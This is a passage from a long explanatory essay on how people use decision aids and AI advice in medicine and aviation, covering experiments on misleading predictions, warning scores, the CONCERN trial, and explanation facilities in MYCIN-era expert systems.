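| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference was between giving physicians a recommendation and giving them options to avoid, so the study does not show that a recommendation beats no advice. It does count against the idea that a single answer stops experts from thinking. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more or less fluid, and these adjusted treatments were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. They were using the machine's output as evidence, as Woods had wanted, although the designers had presented it as an answer. The recommendations still influenced their choices. Physicians chose exactly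 the recommended treatment in 27% of cases, compared with 8% without advice, and did not choose it significantly more often when the recommendation was good.

This study did not directly test evaluative AI, because its lists of options came without arguments for and against each one. It does show that withholding a single answer is not enough to improve decisions. Some physicians found opposing suggestions frustrating, and 23 of those shown what to avoid wrote that they would rather see what to do.

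### Fourteen heuristics and a scale of assertiveness

In December 2025, three researchers in the tradition of cognitive systems engineering condensed its advice into a checklist. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew on 120 articles to write fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, for designing a machine and judging it. They grouped them by five things that people and machines have to do together:

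| Function | Heuristics |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Make each signal easy to notice and to tell from the others; arrange data so that events form visible patterns |
| Making sense of them | Match the display to how complex and uncertain the situation is; show data in the context of the past, the expected future and related data |
| Adapting | Interject no more strongly than necessary; let people take full control; let people become more or less involved as the work requires |
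| Shifting perspective | Show the big picture and the details together; make it easy to move between views and compare them |
| Coordinating | Explain how the machine generally turns data into outputs; explain its current output; make its modes and mode changes clear; make its behaviour predictable; show when it no longer fits the world |

The last heuristic is the most demanding, because a machine often cannot detect its own mistake. If mud covers a driverless car's sensors, the car may treat a clear road as full of obstacles. A display that shows only the obstacles will look normal, but if the display also shows the muddy camera image, a person can see what has gone wrong.

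The rule about interjecting no more strongly than necessary comes with a scale of assertiveness. At the lowest step, the machine does nothing. At each higher step, in order, it displays data neutrally, highlights what seems important, recommends something (as MYCIN did), interrupts the user until they respond, blocks all further work until they meet some condition, and takes over (as MCAS did). The scale ranks how forcefully a machine intrudes on a person's thinking, which levels of automation do not. Its lower steps are not cleanly separated. Jalaeian and colleagues class any technology that makes an inference as at least moderately assertive, but they put highlighting among the least assertive steps, even though a program has to infer what is important before it can highlight it.

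Eight practitioners used a first version of the heuristics to evaluate five designs, and another thirteen each used a revised version on two technologies. Their comments improved the wording of the heuristics. These evaluations do not show that designers who follow the heuristics build machines that people use more successfully, and Jalaeian and colleagues write that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation in practice.

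### Redesigning a hospital warning score

Many hospitals calculate a warning score for each patient by adding up points for abnormal breathing, pulse, blood pressure and other signs. In an invented ward with 30 patients, five get worse on a particular day. The score crosses its threshold for 20 patients, including four of those five. A designer could present it at any step of the scale:

| Step | What the system does | What the step gains | What it costs |
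|---|---|---|---|
| Take over | Summons the emergency team automatically | Help comes even if nobody is watching | The team makes 16 needless visits a day and learns to hurry less |
| Block | Locks the patient's record until a doctor has examined them | A nurse can prevent a needless visit, but nobody can ignore the warning | Staff cannot record urgent treatment in the meantime |
| Interrupt | Opens a pop-up that the nurse must acknowledge | The nurse can dismiss a false warning and carry on | It breaks into other work 20 times a day, and nurses may start dismissing it unread |
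| Recommend | Shows "score 6, request a review" in the record | Nurses can finish what they are doing, and a new nurse knows what to do | A busy nurse may see it late, and it does not show what is wrong |
| Highlight | Marks the readings that have changed most for this patient | The nurse can see what is wrong and judge whether it matters | The nurse must decide what to do, and may overlook readings that are not marked |
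| Display | Plots every reading over the past day against the patient's usual range | The nurse can spot patterns that no designer foresaw | It takes time and skill, and helps only if someone looks |
| Do nothing | Leaves the nurse with the ordinary chart | Nothing misleads or distracts anyone | Nurses must notice all five patients unaided |

The lower steps add information that the score leaves out. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, note that a patient who is getting worse and one who is recovering can produce the same data at one moment, and so receive the same prediction. Suppose two patients both score 6 at noon, but one scored 2 at breakfast and the other 10. Both get the same recommendation, but a graph shows which one needs a doctor. A graph also helps with Jalaeian and colleagues' example of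 a marathon runner whose normal resting pulse is low enough to set off a hospital alarm.

The upper steps save nurses the time they would spend looking at graphs. If each pop-up takes two minutes, 20 a day take 40 minutes. If nurses look at each of the 30 graphs for one minute three times a day, that takes 90 minutes, and a patient can still get worse between rounds.

A designer can combine steps. The ward could display and highlight the readings for everyone, and interrupt nurses only when the score is very high. If that happened for four patients a day, three of whom were really getting worse, the pop-ups would take eight minutes a day and nurses would have reason to believe them. The other two patients who were getting worse would depend on a nurse reading the graphs correctly. That may be acceptable by day with experienced staff, but not at night with one new nurse for the whole ward.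 There is little evidence of how large these benefits and drawbacks are in practice, apart from an experiment in which nurses judged patients with an AI's predictions, with annotated readings, or with both.

### Time, training and expense

The objection about time has the clearest support. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, and were no more accurate. The extra 20 seconds hardly matter for a doctor with one difficult diagnosis, but they add up to more than five hours for someone with 1,000 claims to process. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study of Miller's approach, likewise recommends it where the decision maker has time to explore. But Mastrianni and colleagues found that their display did not delay decisions, probably because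 nobody had to operate it. In about half of the decisions, providers gave a first answer before they had heard any examination findings, which leaves no time for a tool that has to be questioned.

These designs also require more skill from their users. A nurse who does not know what a falling blood pressure means gets little from a graph of it, and "score 6, request a review" may help that nurse more. But some displays reduce the skill a task requires. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, a review by the makers of Visual Clot, describes a test of that display, which turns blood-clotting test results into an animated picture of a clot. Among 60 doctors, the typical share of correct treatment decisions was 100% with the picture and 44% with the usual output. A picture that makes the right treatment so obvious is close to a finished answer. If the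 software draws the clot wrongly, a doctor who cannot read the original output has no way to notice.

It is harder to judge which approach takes more work. Someone has to study each kind of plant or ward before designing an ecological display for it, and may have to start again after testing, as Jungk and colleagues did. A program that gives answers can learn from existing records, and one program can serve many hospitals. Building such a program can still be slow, since each of INTERNIST-1's disease profiles usually took weeks to write. A good display may also stay useful for longer. One based on the balance of water in a tank stays correct for as long as the tank is in use, while MYCIN's knowledge soon went out of date. That advantage is greatest in engineered plants, where designers know the laws that govern the process. Doctors know no such laws for most diseases, so a medical display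 has to rely more on patterns in past patients, which can change.

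## Whether people can tell when the machine is wrong

Nurses need to notice when software has misled them, whether it shows them a graph or tells them "score 6, request a review". In 1985, Woods found almost no research on how well people do this. Researchers at Ohio State University later ran two experiments on it, one with airline pilots and the other mostly with nursing students.

### Thirty pilots and a storm over Texas

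Airline crews often change their route mid-flight to avoid bad weather. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a program for planning these changes. It displayed the plane's route on a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and calculated how much fuel and time a new route would take. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program, trained them for about an hour and a half, and gave them all the same four flights to plan.

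| Version | What the program did | Pilots who chose its good route on the first flight | Pilots who chose its poor route on the third flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | Calculated fuel, time and the best altitudes for routes the pilot drew | 2 of 10, without a suggestion | 1 of 10, without a suggestion |
| Suggestions on request | Also found the shortest route within the pilot's limits for turbulence and rain | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
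| Automatic suggestions | Also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On the first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, most pilots who drew their own route stayed further from the storm than the program's route did, though both choices were reasonable that day. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to the screen. Pilots drawing a route had to choose it point by point, so they looked closely at one stretch near the forecast storm and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were given a suggestion saw the whole route on a map of the country, where it looked fine.

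For the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, Layton and colleagues picked weather in which the program would give bad advice. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, and some rose to 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the plane's maximum altitude. The program treated the forecast as certain. With its limits set to no turbulence and no rain, it found an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily grow and merge. A western route was clearly better, but the program found it only if the pilot allowed a little turbulence and rain.

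Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the eastern route chose it, compared with one of the ten who got no suggestion. Woods would have predicted a difference in this direction, but with groups of ten, a difference of three pilots could easily be chance. The statistical evidence for a difference on the first flight is much stronger, though nobody chose badly there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a suggestion changes how pilots think about uncertainty, but weak evidence of how often this leads them to a bad decision.

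The pilots who accepted the bad route had not simply obeyed the program. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. Several tried the western route, rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast near its end, and went back to the program's route without examining it as strictly. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. Someone can look at several alternatives and still judge them badly if they fall back on the machine's answer.

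Pilots without suggestions made other mistakes. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten who sketched their own routes went south around a storm and into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. All ten with automatic suggestions went north. Over Texas, one pilot chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion, because he picked each point separately and never compared whole routes. Another went all the way around the storms, using 24% more fuel than the western route.

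Layton and colleagues therefore thought the advice to keep people involved by giving them more of the work was too simple for designers to follow. They suggested that the program offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them. They also warned that pilots might then consider only those routes.

### Nurses with a misleading prediction

A much larger experiment appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe it for general readers in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge ten real intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and they worked under four conditions: with no AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency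 care, with AI annotations that marked relevant readings, or with both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest. Participants did 53% to 67% better than people without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the prediction as a solid red bar that outweighed everything else on the screen.

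These percentages compare people who had the AI with people who did not. They cannot be changes in the share of patients judged correctly, because nobody can lose more than 100% of their correct answers. Morey and colleagues do not give the formula in their article, but one measure that can fall by more than 100% is the gap between people's concern for emergency patients and their concern for the others. In an invented example, the average ratings might be:

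| | Emergency patients | Other patients | Gap | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Correct predictions | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 60% better |
| Misleading predictions | 5.0 | 5.3 | −0.3 | 110% worse |

On this measure, people who do 100% worse cannot tell the two groups apart, and people who do even worse are more worried about the wrong patients. If the percentages instead describe the size of people's errors, 100% worse means that their ratings were twice as far from the right ones. Morey and colleagues write that when a prediction misled participants, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. That fits the first reading better but does not rule out the second. Neither reading means that people misjudged twice as many patients.

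Some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong were easy for people working without AI. The person and the machine had different weaknesses, as in the diverse designs that Woods had recommended, and together they would have beaten either alone if each had deferred to the other at the right times. But participants did not reliably recognise the wrong predictions, so the machine's mistakes cancelled out their own strengths. Something similar probably happened to the pilots, who must have known that forecasts of summer storms are uncertain. In 1985 Woods had worried that users would lose the skill they needed to check a machine. In these experiments people had the relevant skill, at least when they worked alone, but failed to apply it once they saw an answer.

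The nurse study has weaknesses too. Nearly all the participants were students, who may defer to a machine more readily than a nurse with 20 years on a ward. Morey and colleagues allowed for clinical experience in their analysis, and say that in other studies years of experience did not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes. But 12 licensed nurses are too few to show much about experts. Participants also could not go to the bedside and look at the patient. There were only ten cases, so the results for the most misleading predictions must depend on very few patients. And Woods, whose prediction the study tested, co-wrote it and served on Layton's dissertation committee for the pilot study.

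### Joint activity testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method joint activity testing. Morey and Rayo define it in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* as measuring how well people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases. The testers first choose cases that range from easy to very hard, including some that the machine handles well, some moderately well and some that it gets wrong. People then work through the cases with and without the machine, and the testers plot performance against difficulty. A brittle combination of person and machine does well up to a certain level of difficulty, after which its performance drops steeply. The shape of the curve also helps the testers estimate performance on cases they did not include.

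An average can hide such a drop. Suppose an aid gives these results in 1,000 cases:

| Invented cases | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 882 (90%) | 931 (95%) |
| Unusual | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 898 (89.8%) | 935 (93.5%) |

The overall score rises by almost four points, but errors in unusual cases rise from 4 to 16. The aid corrects errors in 49 ordinary cases and causes errors in 12 unusual ones, so it does more harm than good if a mistake in an unusual case is more than about four times as serious as one in an ordinary case. A tester who looks only at the bottom row cannot see this. A random sample of 100 cases also has about a 13% chance of including no unusual cases, which is why Morey and colleagues deliberately choose difficult ones.

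They also insist on including people, because it is hard to predict from a design how people will respond to it. Layton and colleagues expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, and built the Texas flight around that idea. But they did not foresee the same effect on the flight from Portland, and noted that they had overlooked the uncertain weather just as their pilots did.

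The inventors of joint activity testing admit that it is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and most of their earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the field, calls their work promising but "not yet definitive". The tests use deliberately chosen hard cases, which, like the staged failures in cockpit simulators, do not show how often people will meet such cases. A hospital therefore cannot use these tests alone to decide whether to buy the machine.

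### The CONCERN trial

For that decision, a hospital needs to know what happens to patients. The best evidence comes from a trial of a warning score called CONCERN. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a year-long test at each of two American health systems. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units either to see the score or to continue usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

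CONCERN looks for evidence that nurses are worried, such as more frequent checks and extra notes, whereas other scores add up abnormal vital signs. A nurse may notice that a patient looks paler or is slightly confused well before the vital signs change, but other staff rarely read what nurses record, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which describes the model. CONCERN shows its result as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name and updates it every hour. The icon does not interrupt doctors and nurses, who can open it for details.

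Patients in units with the score had a 35.6% lower risk of dying in hospital. NEJM Journal Watch gives death rates of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or about one fewer death per 250 patients. Stays were more than half a day shorter on average, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unexpected transfers to intensive care among the outcomes to reduce, but they rose by about 25%. Staff may have rescued patients by moving them sooner, or moved some who did not need it. Rossetti and colleagues (2024) counted deaths that were the patient's first serious event, so a patient who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there would apparently not be in the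 total. The extra transfers may therefore explain some of the fall in deaths.

Even with that doubt, the trial seriously challenges the conclusion, drawn from the nurse study, that hospitals should avoid AI warnings. CONCERN must sometimes have been wrong, and its users had no special means of telling when, yet patients seem to have done better overall. The two studies are compatible because Morey and colleagues measured the effects of very good and very bad predictions, while Rossetti and colleagues measured the net effect of everything the score displayed. If 95 of 10,000 patients die without the score and 55 of 10,000 die with it, the score may have saved 40 people and harmed nobody, or saved 45 and contributed to five deaths. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a hospital choosing only whether to have the score would want it in either case.

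The trial gives less support to the case for machines that deliver finished answers. The icon leaves staff to decide what to do and draws on what nurses have already noticed, so it does more to share one person's judgement with the team than to replace anyone's. A program that diagnosed the patient from laboratory results might have affected staff differently.

Accurate warnings have also failed to help. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), 10.4% of patients who set off an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others, so the alerts identified the right people. But sending the alerts to a nurse did not change how many patients died or went to intensive care. CONCERN may have done better because the whole team could see its icon, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to be sure.

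### How often a machine can mislead before it does harm

The results of the nurse study allow a rough estimate of how common misleading outputs have to be before they outweigh the good ones. Let *G* be the average gain from a good output, *L* the average loss from a misleading one, and *m* the share of outputs that mislead. The aid does harm on balance when *mL* is greater than (1 − *m*)*G*, which means when

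*m* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

This resembles the earlier inequality for filtering, but it applies to degrees of concern as well as to right and wrong answers. If *G* is between 53 and 67 and *L* is between 96 and 120, the break-even share is between 31% and 41%. On these figures, the predictions would help on average even if one in four was badly misleading. A tool can therefore fit Morey and colleagues' heading, "Slightly better… or much, much worse", and still be useful.

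But the estimate depends on generous assumptions. It treats every output as either very good or very bad, though most fall somewhere between, and it counts every change in concern as equally important. A missed emergency can kill, while a good prediction often only confirms what the nurse already thought. If the harm from a misleading output matters ten times as much as the benefit of a good one, the break-even share falls to between 4% and 7%.

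The break-even share also depends on how well people do without AI. They did well on some of the cases where the algorithm was wrong, so they had more to lose there. If their unaided score was twice as high in those cases as in the others, and each percentage is relative to the unaided score for its own kind of case, a break-even share of 36% drops to about 22%.

The pilots' results show that gains and losses can differ in kind. On 500 hypothetical flights, automatic suggestions might be good 490 times and misleading ten times. If the good ones helped as much as on the flight from Oakland and the bad ones hurt as much as on the flight over Texas, about 196 crews would each save eight minutes, or 26 hours in total, and three more crews would set off between severe storms. Those crews could still turn away later, but few airlines would accept the trade, even though the suggestions would help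 65 times as many flights as they harmed.

Real systems differ greatly in how often they mislead people. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compares six warning scores on 362,926 hospital encounters. An AI score called eCART did best, but NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, did better than the other two AI scores. At the same level of risk, the share of alarms that were real was more than 60% higher for eCART than for one of those two. *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes tests of models that predict deaths in hospital, by researchers led by a team at Virginia Tech. The models missed 66% of cases with critically abnormal vital signs or other signs of severe decline. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the score it buys will bring the benefit found in the CONCERN trial.

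Developers can reduce *m* by correcting each failure they find. Morey and colleagues warn against relying on this alone, because no test will reveal every failure and a correction can introduce new ones. They would put more effort into helping staff recognise a failure and recover from it, which reduces *L*.

The break-even share rises only if people become better at ignoring the machine when it is wrong without also ignoring it more often when it is right. Making the machine less influential is not enough. Annotations alone produced a smaller gain and a smaller loss than predictions did, but if a design halves both, the break-even share does not change.

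## Whether showing the machine's rules explains its advice

An explanation might help people tell a machine's good advice from its bad advice, so that they could reject only the bad. MYCIN's builders added explanations for a different reason. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected that doctors would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) thought explanations could also help users discover that a case lay beyond a program's expertise.

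### Reading back the rules

MYCIN kept a record of every goal it pursued, every rule it tried for that goal, and whether the rule succeeded. Its builders wrote the rules using only about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a sentence.

When a user typed WHY, MYCIN printed the rule that needed the answer to its current question, along with the goal that rule served. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain of reasoning, to the rule that needed that goal. Typing HOW moved down the chain, to the rules or answers that had established a fact.

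Suppose a much smaller program of the same kind is investigating an infected hand, and its seventh question is whether the patient keeps a cat. An invented trace might look like this:

| Command | What the program looks up | What it prints |
|---|---|---|
| WHY | The rule that needs the answer | This will help to determine whether the wound is an animal bite. It is already known that the wound is a puncture on the hand. Therefore, if the patient keeps a cat, there is evidence (0.6) that the wound is an animal bite. [Rule 12] |
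| WHY, a second time | The rule that needs that conclusion | This will help to determine the organism causing the infection. It is already known that the hand swelled within a day. Therefore, if the wound is an animal bite, there is evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Pasteurella*. [Rule 30] |
| HOW, about the swelling | The source of that fact | You said so in answer to question 4. |

If the user answers yes, a program that works like MYCIN multiplies the two certainties and gives *Pasteurella* a certainty of 0.42.

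Users could also ask about conclusions that MYCIN had not reached. In one example from Scott and colleagues, a user asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN finds the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and reports that the rule requires a round organism, whereas this one is rod-shaped.

An important strength of these traces was that they accurately described what the program did. Some other programs printed text that a programmer had written in advance, and Swartout pointed out that a programmer could change such a program and forget to change the text.

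### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. In April 1975 he wrote an essay asking why the rule was so difficult to understand.

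MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight. Clancey gave the reason in a 1983 article. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that tetracycline builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, and people do not want blackened teeth. MYCIN could print the rule, but it had no record of the steps that connected the patient's age to the advice.

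MYCIN could prescribe well without the reasoning behind its rule against giving tetracycline to children, but a doctor may need that reasoning in an unusual case. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, discoloured teeth are an acceptable side effect. A doctor who knows that this is the reason for the rule can decide to break it, while a doctor who sees only the rule cannot tell whether the side effect is minor or fatal.

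Some rules, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, don't need this much support. Rules that depend on a cause are harder to explain. Even the doctors who supplied them often struggled to justify them, because they had stopped thinking about the intermediate steps or had never learned them.

A satisfying explanation may also be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considered it a useful way to remember the rule. So a user's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that the reasoning behind the advice is sound.

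A doctor could misread even the numbers in a trace. In MYCIN's causal rules, the certainty factor generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment, so reading 0.4 as a probability would have been a mistake.

The trace also left out the strategy behind the order of the questions, though sometimes there was no strategy. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which its builders had entered them. It could therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

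In other cases the builders had a reason but did not record it. The alcoholism rule first checks that the patient is over 17, because the program should not ask about a child's drinking. When MYCIN prints the rule, this condition looks like medical evidence about the infection. Other rules establish that the patient has meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial. That order follows a sensible plan, working from general diseases to specific ones, but MYCIN cannot display the plan.

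### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey tried to supply the missing strategy in his teaching program, NEOMYCIN. Clancey and Letsinger describe in *NEOMYCIN* how they separated the program's medical knowledge from its method of diagnosis. The method consisted of metarules, or rules for choosing what to do next. By 1983 there were 74 of them, and none mentioned medicine. One favoured general questions over specific ones.

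*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) shows the result in a consultation about Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. When NEOMYCIN asks whether she has a fever and the user types WHY, it prints that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. When it later asks whether she has recently been in hospital, its explanation is that it is completing the picture by looking into her medical history. A student could use the same plan with another patient.

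NEOMYCIN still did not store the medical reasons for its rules. Clancey wrote a separate demonstration program that related MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. To explain the alcoholism rule, the program printed that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs and are less able to resist infection. Readers had to supply the remaining steps from their own knowledge. In trials of NEOMYCIN, Hasling and colleagues likewise found that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy.

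William Swartout built XPLAIN to supply the missing reasons. He had been working with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. If a user asked why this program requested the patient's calcium level, it displayed a message that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium. It could also list its steps, but the list mixed medicine with record keeping, such as adding a condition to the "reasons of reduction". Swartout compared such a program to someone who can bake an excellent cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, because the recipe doesn't include the reasons for its steps.

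His solution was to have a computer write the advice program and record its reasons as it did so. It worked from a store of facts and a store of principles:

1. The facts included that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis all make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely.
2. One principle was to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to the drug's dangers.
3. The computer searched the facts for conditions that fitted the principle, and found low potassium and high calcium.
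4. It wrote an instruction to reduce the dose for each condition, and kept a record linking the instruction to the facts and the principle.

When a user asked why the finished program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN used this record to print an explanation that low potassium and digitalis could together disturb the heart's rhythm, so the program would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the user then asked about calcium, XPLAIN printed a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

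These explanations were much better, but they had gaps. The developer supplied any numerical constants XPLAIN needed, so the program could explain why a dose should be lowered but not why it should be cut by exactly one quarter. It also could not clarify what a question meant. When Swartout watched medical students and junior doctors use the older program in 1979, one of them did not know how to answer a question about whether the patient's kidney function was "stable", because it was poor but not changing. If a user guesses wrongly, the program will justify its advice just as fluently using a false fact.

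### Justifying an answer and judging it

Whereas Clancey and Swartout objected to the content of explanations, Woods objected to their role in the decision. His hypothetical consultant justifies its answer only after giving it. By then the user can do no more than accept or override the answer, however full the justification is.

This criticism does not fully apply to MYCIN, because doctors could type WHY to inspect its line of reasoning before it reached an answer. But they could not suggest a different line of reasoning.

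Woods also asked how much expertise people need to recognise a situation that is beyond the machine's capabilities. A trace gives them little help with this because it covers only what the program considered. Suppose the patient with the infected hand does keep a cat, but stabbed herself while opening oysters. The cause may be *Vibrio vulnificus*, a dangerous seawater bacterium. If no rule mentions seafood, the program will never ask about it and will reach the wrong conclusion, even though every line of the trace correctly applies a reasonable rule.

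Clancey describes a real case in which meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* unexpectedly appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. People usually caught the fungus by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but freak winds had carried it to the coast. MYCIN's rules could not deal with this, but a doctor who understood how the disease spread could make sense of it.

Swartout's hope was therefore partly justified. A causal explanation can show a user that the reason for a rule does not apply to this patient, or matters less than something else, but it cannot show what the program's builders left out.

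How much an explanation helps depends on whether it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time, and users find its explanations convincing for 95% of its right answers. The table compares two invented kinds of explanation:

| Share of wrong answers with a convincing explanation | Chance that the answer is right if the explanation convinces | Chance that the answer is right if it does not |
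|---|---|---|
| 85% | 91% | 75% |
| 30% | 97% | 39% |

Some explanations are about as convincing when the program's answer is wrong as when it is right. Finding one convincing tells users almost nothing new, and if they find it unconvincing, the answer is still probably right. Other explanations tend to be less convincing when the answer is wrong, so users who are unconvinced have good reason to look for another answer. When an error comes from a missing rule, a trace of the rules the program used is likely to be about as convincing as it would be for a correct answer, because it omits whatever the program overlooked.

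### Acceptance, understanding and better decisions

The best-known experiment on these explanations measured acceptance. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Richard Ye and Paul Johnson had 20 practising auditors evaluate a simulated expert system's conclusions. They received three types of explanation: a trace of the program's steps, a justification of its reasoning, and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

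This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that users want more than a trace. But Ye and Johnson measured how much the auditors believed the conclusions, and did not test whether explanations helped them tell good conclusions from bad ones.

Accepting more of a machine's advice can improve decisions even if users catch fewer of its errors. In the earlier example of a machine that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the user and the machine together are right in only 881 if the user rejects 20% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. If explanations make the user more trusting, so that they reject only 5% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the pair is right in about 900 cases, no better than the machine alone. The explanations help only because the user overrules the machine less often, which could make decisions worse if the machine were less accurate.

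An experiment by Jaap Suermondt and Gregory Cooper is more encouraging, because it measured decisions. *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (1993) describes their test of a program that used probabilities to diagnose problems during anaesthesia. People who saw explanations of the program's conclusions diagnosed more accurately than people who used it without them. They were also more confident in their own conclusions and more critical of the program. One experiment in one field is not conclusive, but it is evidence against the claim that explanations only make people more compliant.

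Later researchers have agreed that user acceptance is not enough. In their 2019 review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, including both Klein and Clancey, recommend measuring how well the person and the machine perform together.

### What a trace is good for

Defenders of rule traces can reply that people use them for more than deciding whether to accept an answer. Hasling and colleagues list three uses: helping developers test and correct a program, assuring skilled users that its reasoning is appropriate, and teaching beginners.

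The first use is the easiest to defend. When a specialist objects to a program's conclusion, the developer can trace the conclusion to the rule responsible and correct it, or, if the program missed a diagnosis, find the condition that blocked it. But the developer has a great advantage over a doctor on a ward, because the specialist has already said that the answer is wrong.

A skilled user can sometimes find a doubtful step without that help. In the case of the infected hand, a doctor who reads the trace will see that the program inferred a bite because the patient keeps a cat. This inference is weak, and the doctor can easily check it by asking the patient how she hurt her hand. Her answer will reveal the oysters, which no rule mentions. A program that printed only "*Pasteurella*, 0.42" would have given the doctor much less reason to ask.

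Showing the program's rules helps when its mistake is close to a step that looks weak to an expert. It would have been less useful in the *Coccidioides* outbreak, because a trace showing that the patient had not visited the San Joaquin Valley would have looked sound and given a doctor no reason to ask about the wind.

Clancey later suggested a more direct way to teach people a program's limits. He wrote in 1993 that he should have given MYCIN to medical students, shown them cases it handled well, and then challenged them to defeat it. The students would have picked new cases from the clinic and explained why the program failed on them.

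## Whether explainable AI helps the person decide

When machine learning replaced handwritten rules, programs could no longer print a trace like MYCIN's. A deep neural network learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights, and a doctor could learn nothing from a list of them. Research in explainable AI tries to give people a usable account of what such a system does. Clancey, Klein and the psychologists Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller joined a project that did much to establish the field, and all four criticised how most of the field approached this task.

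### DARPA's program

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended user as someone who depends on a machine's recommendations or actions. For example, an intelligence analyst has to decide which of a system's alerts to pursue when many are false, and an operator has to choose which missions to give a self-driving vehicle. These users were supposed to learn from explanations when the system would succeed or fail and when to trust it.

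Eleven teams developed explanation techniques. Some altered neural networks to learn features people could recognise. Others used models that are easier to follow, such as lists of rules. Still others varied a finished system's inputs and fitted a simpler model to its outputs, without looking inside it.

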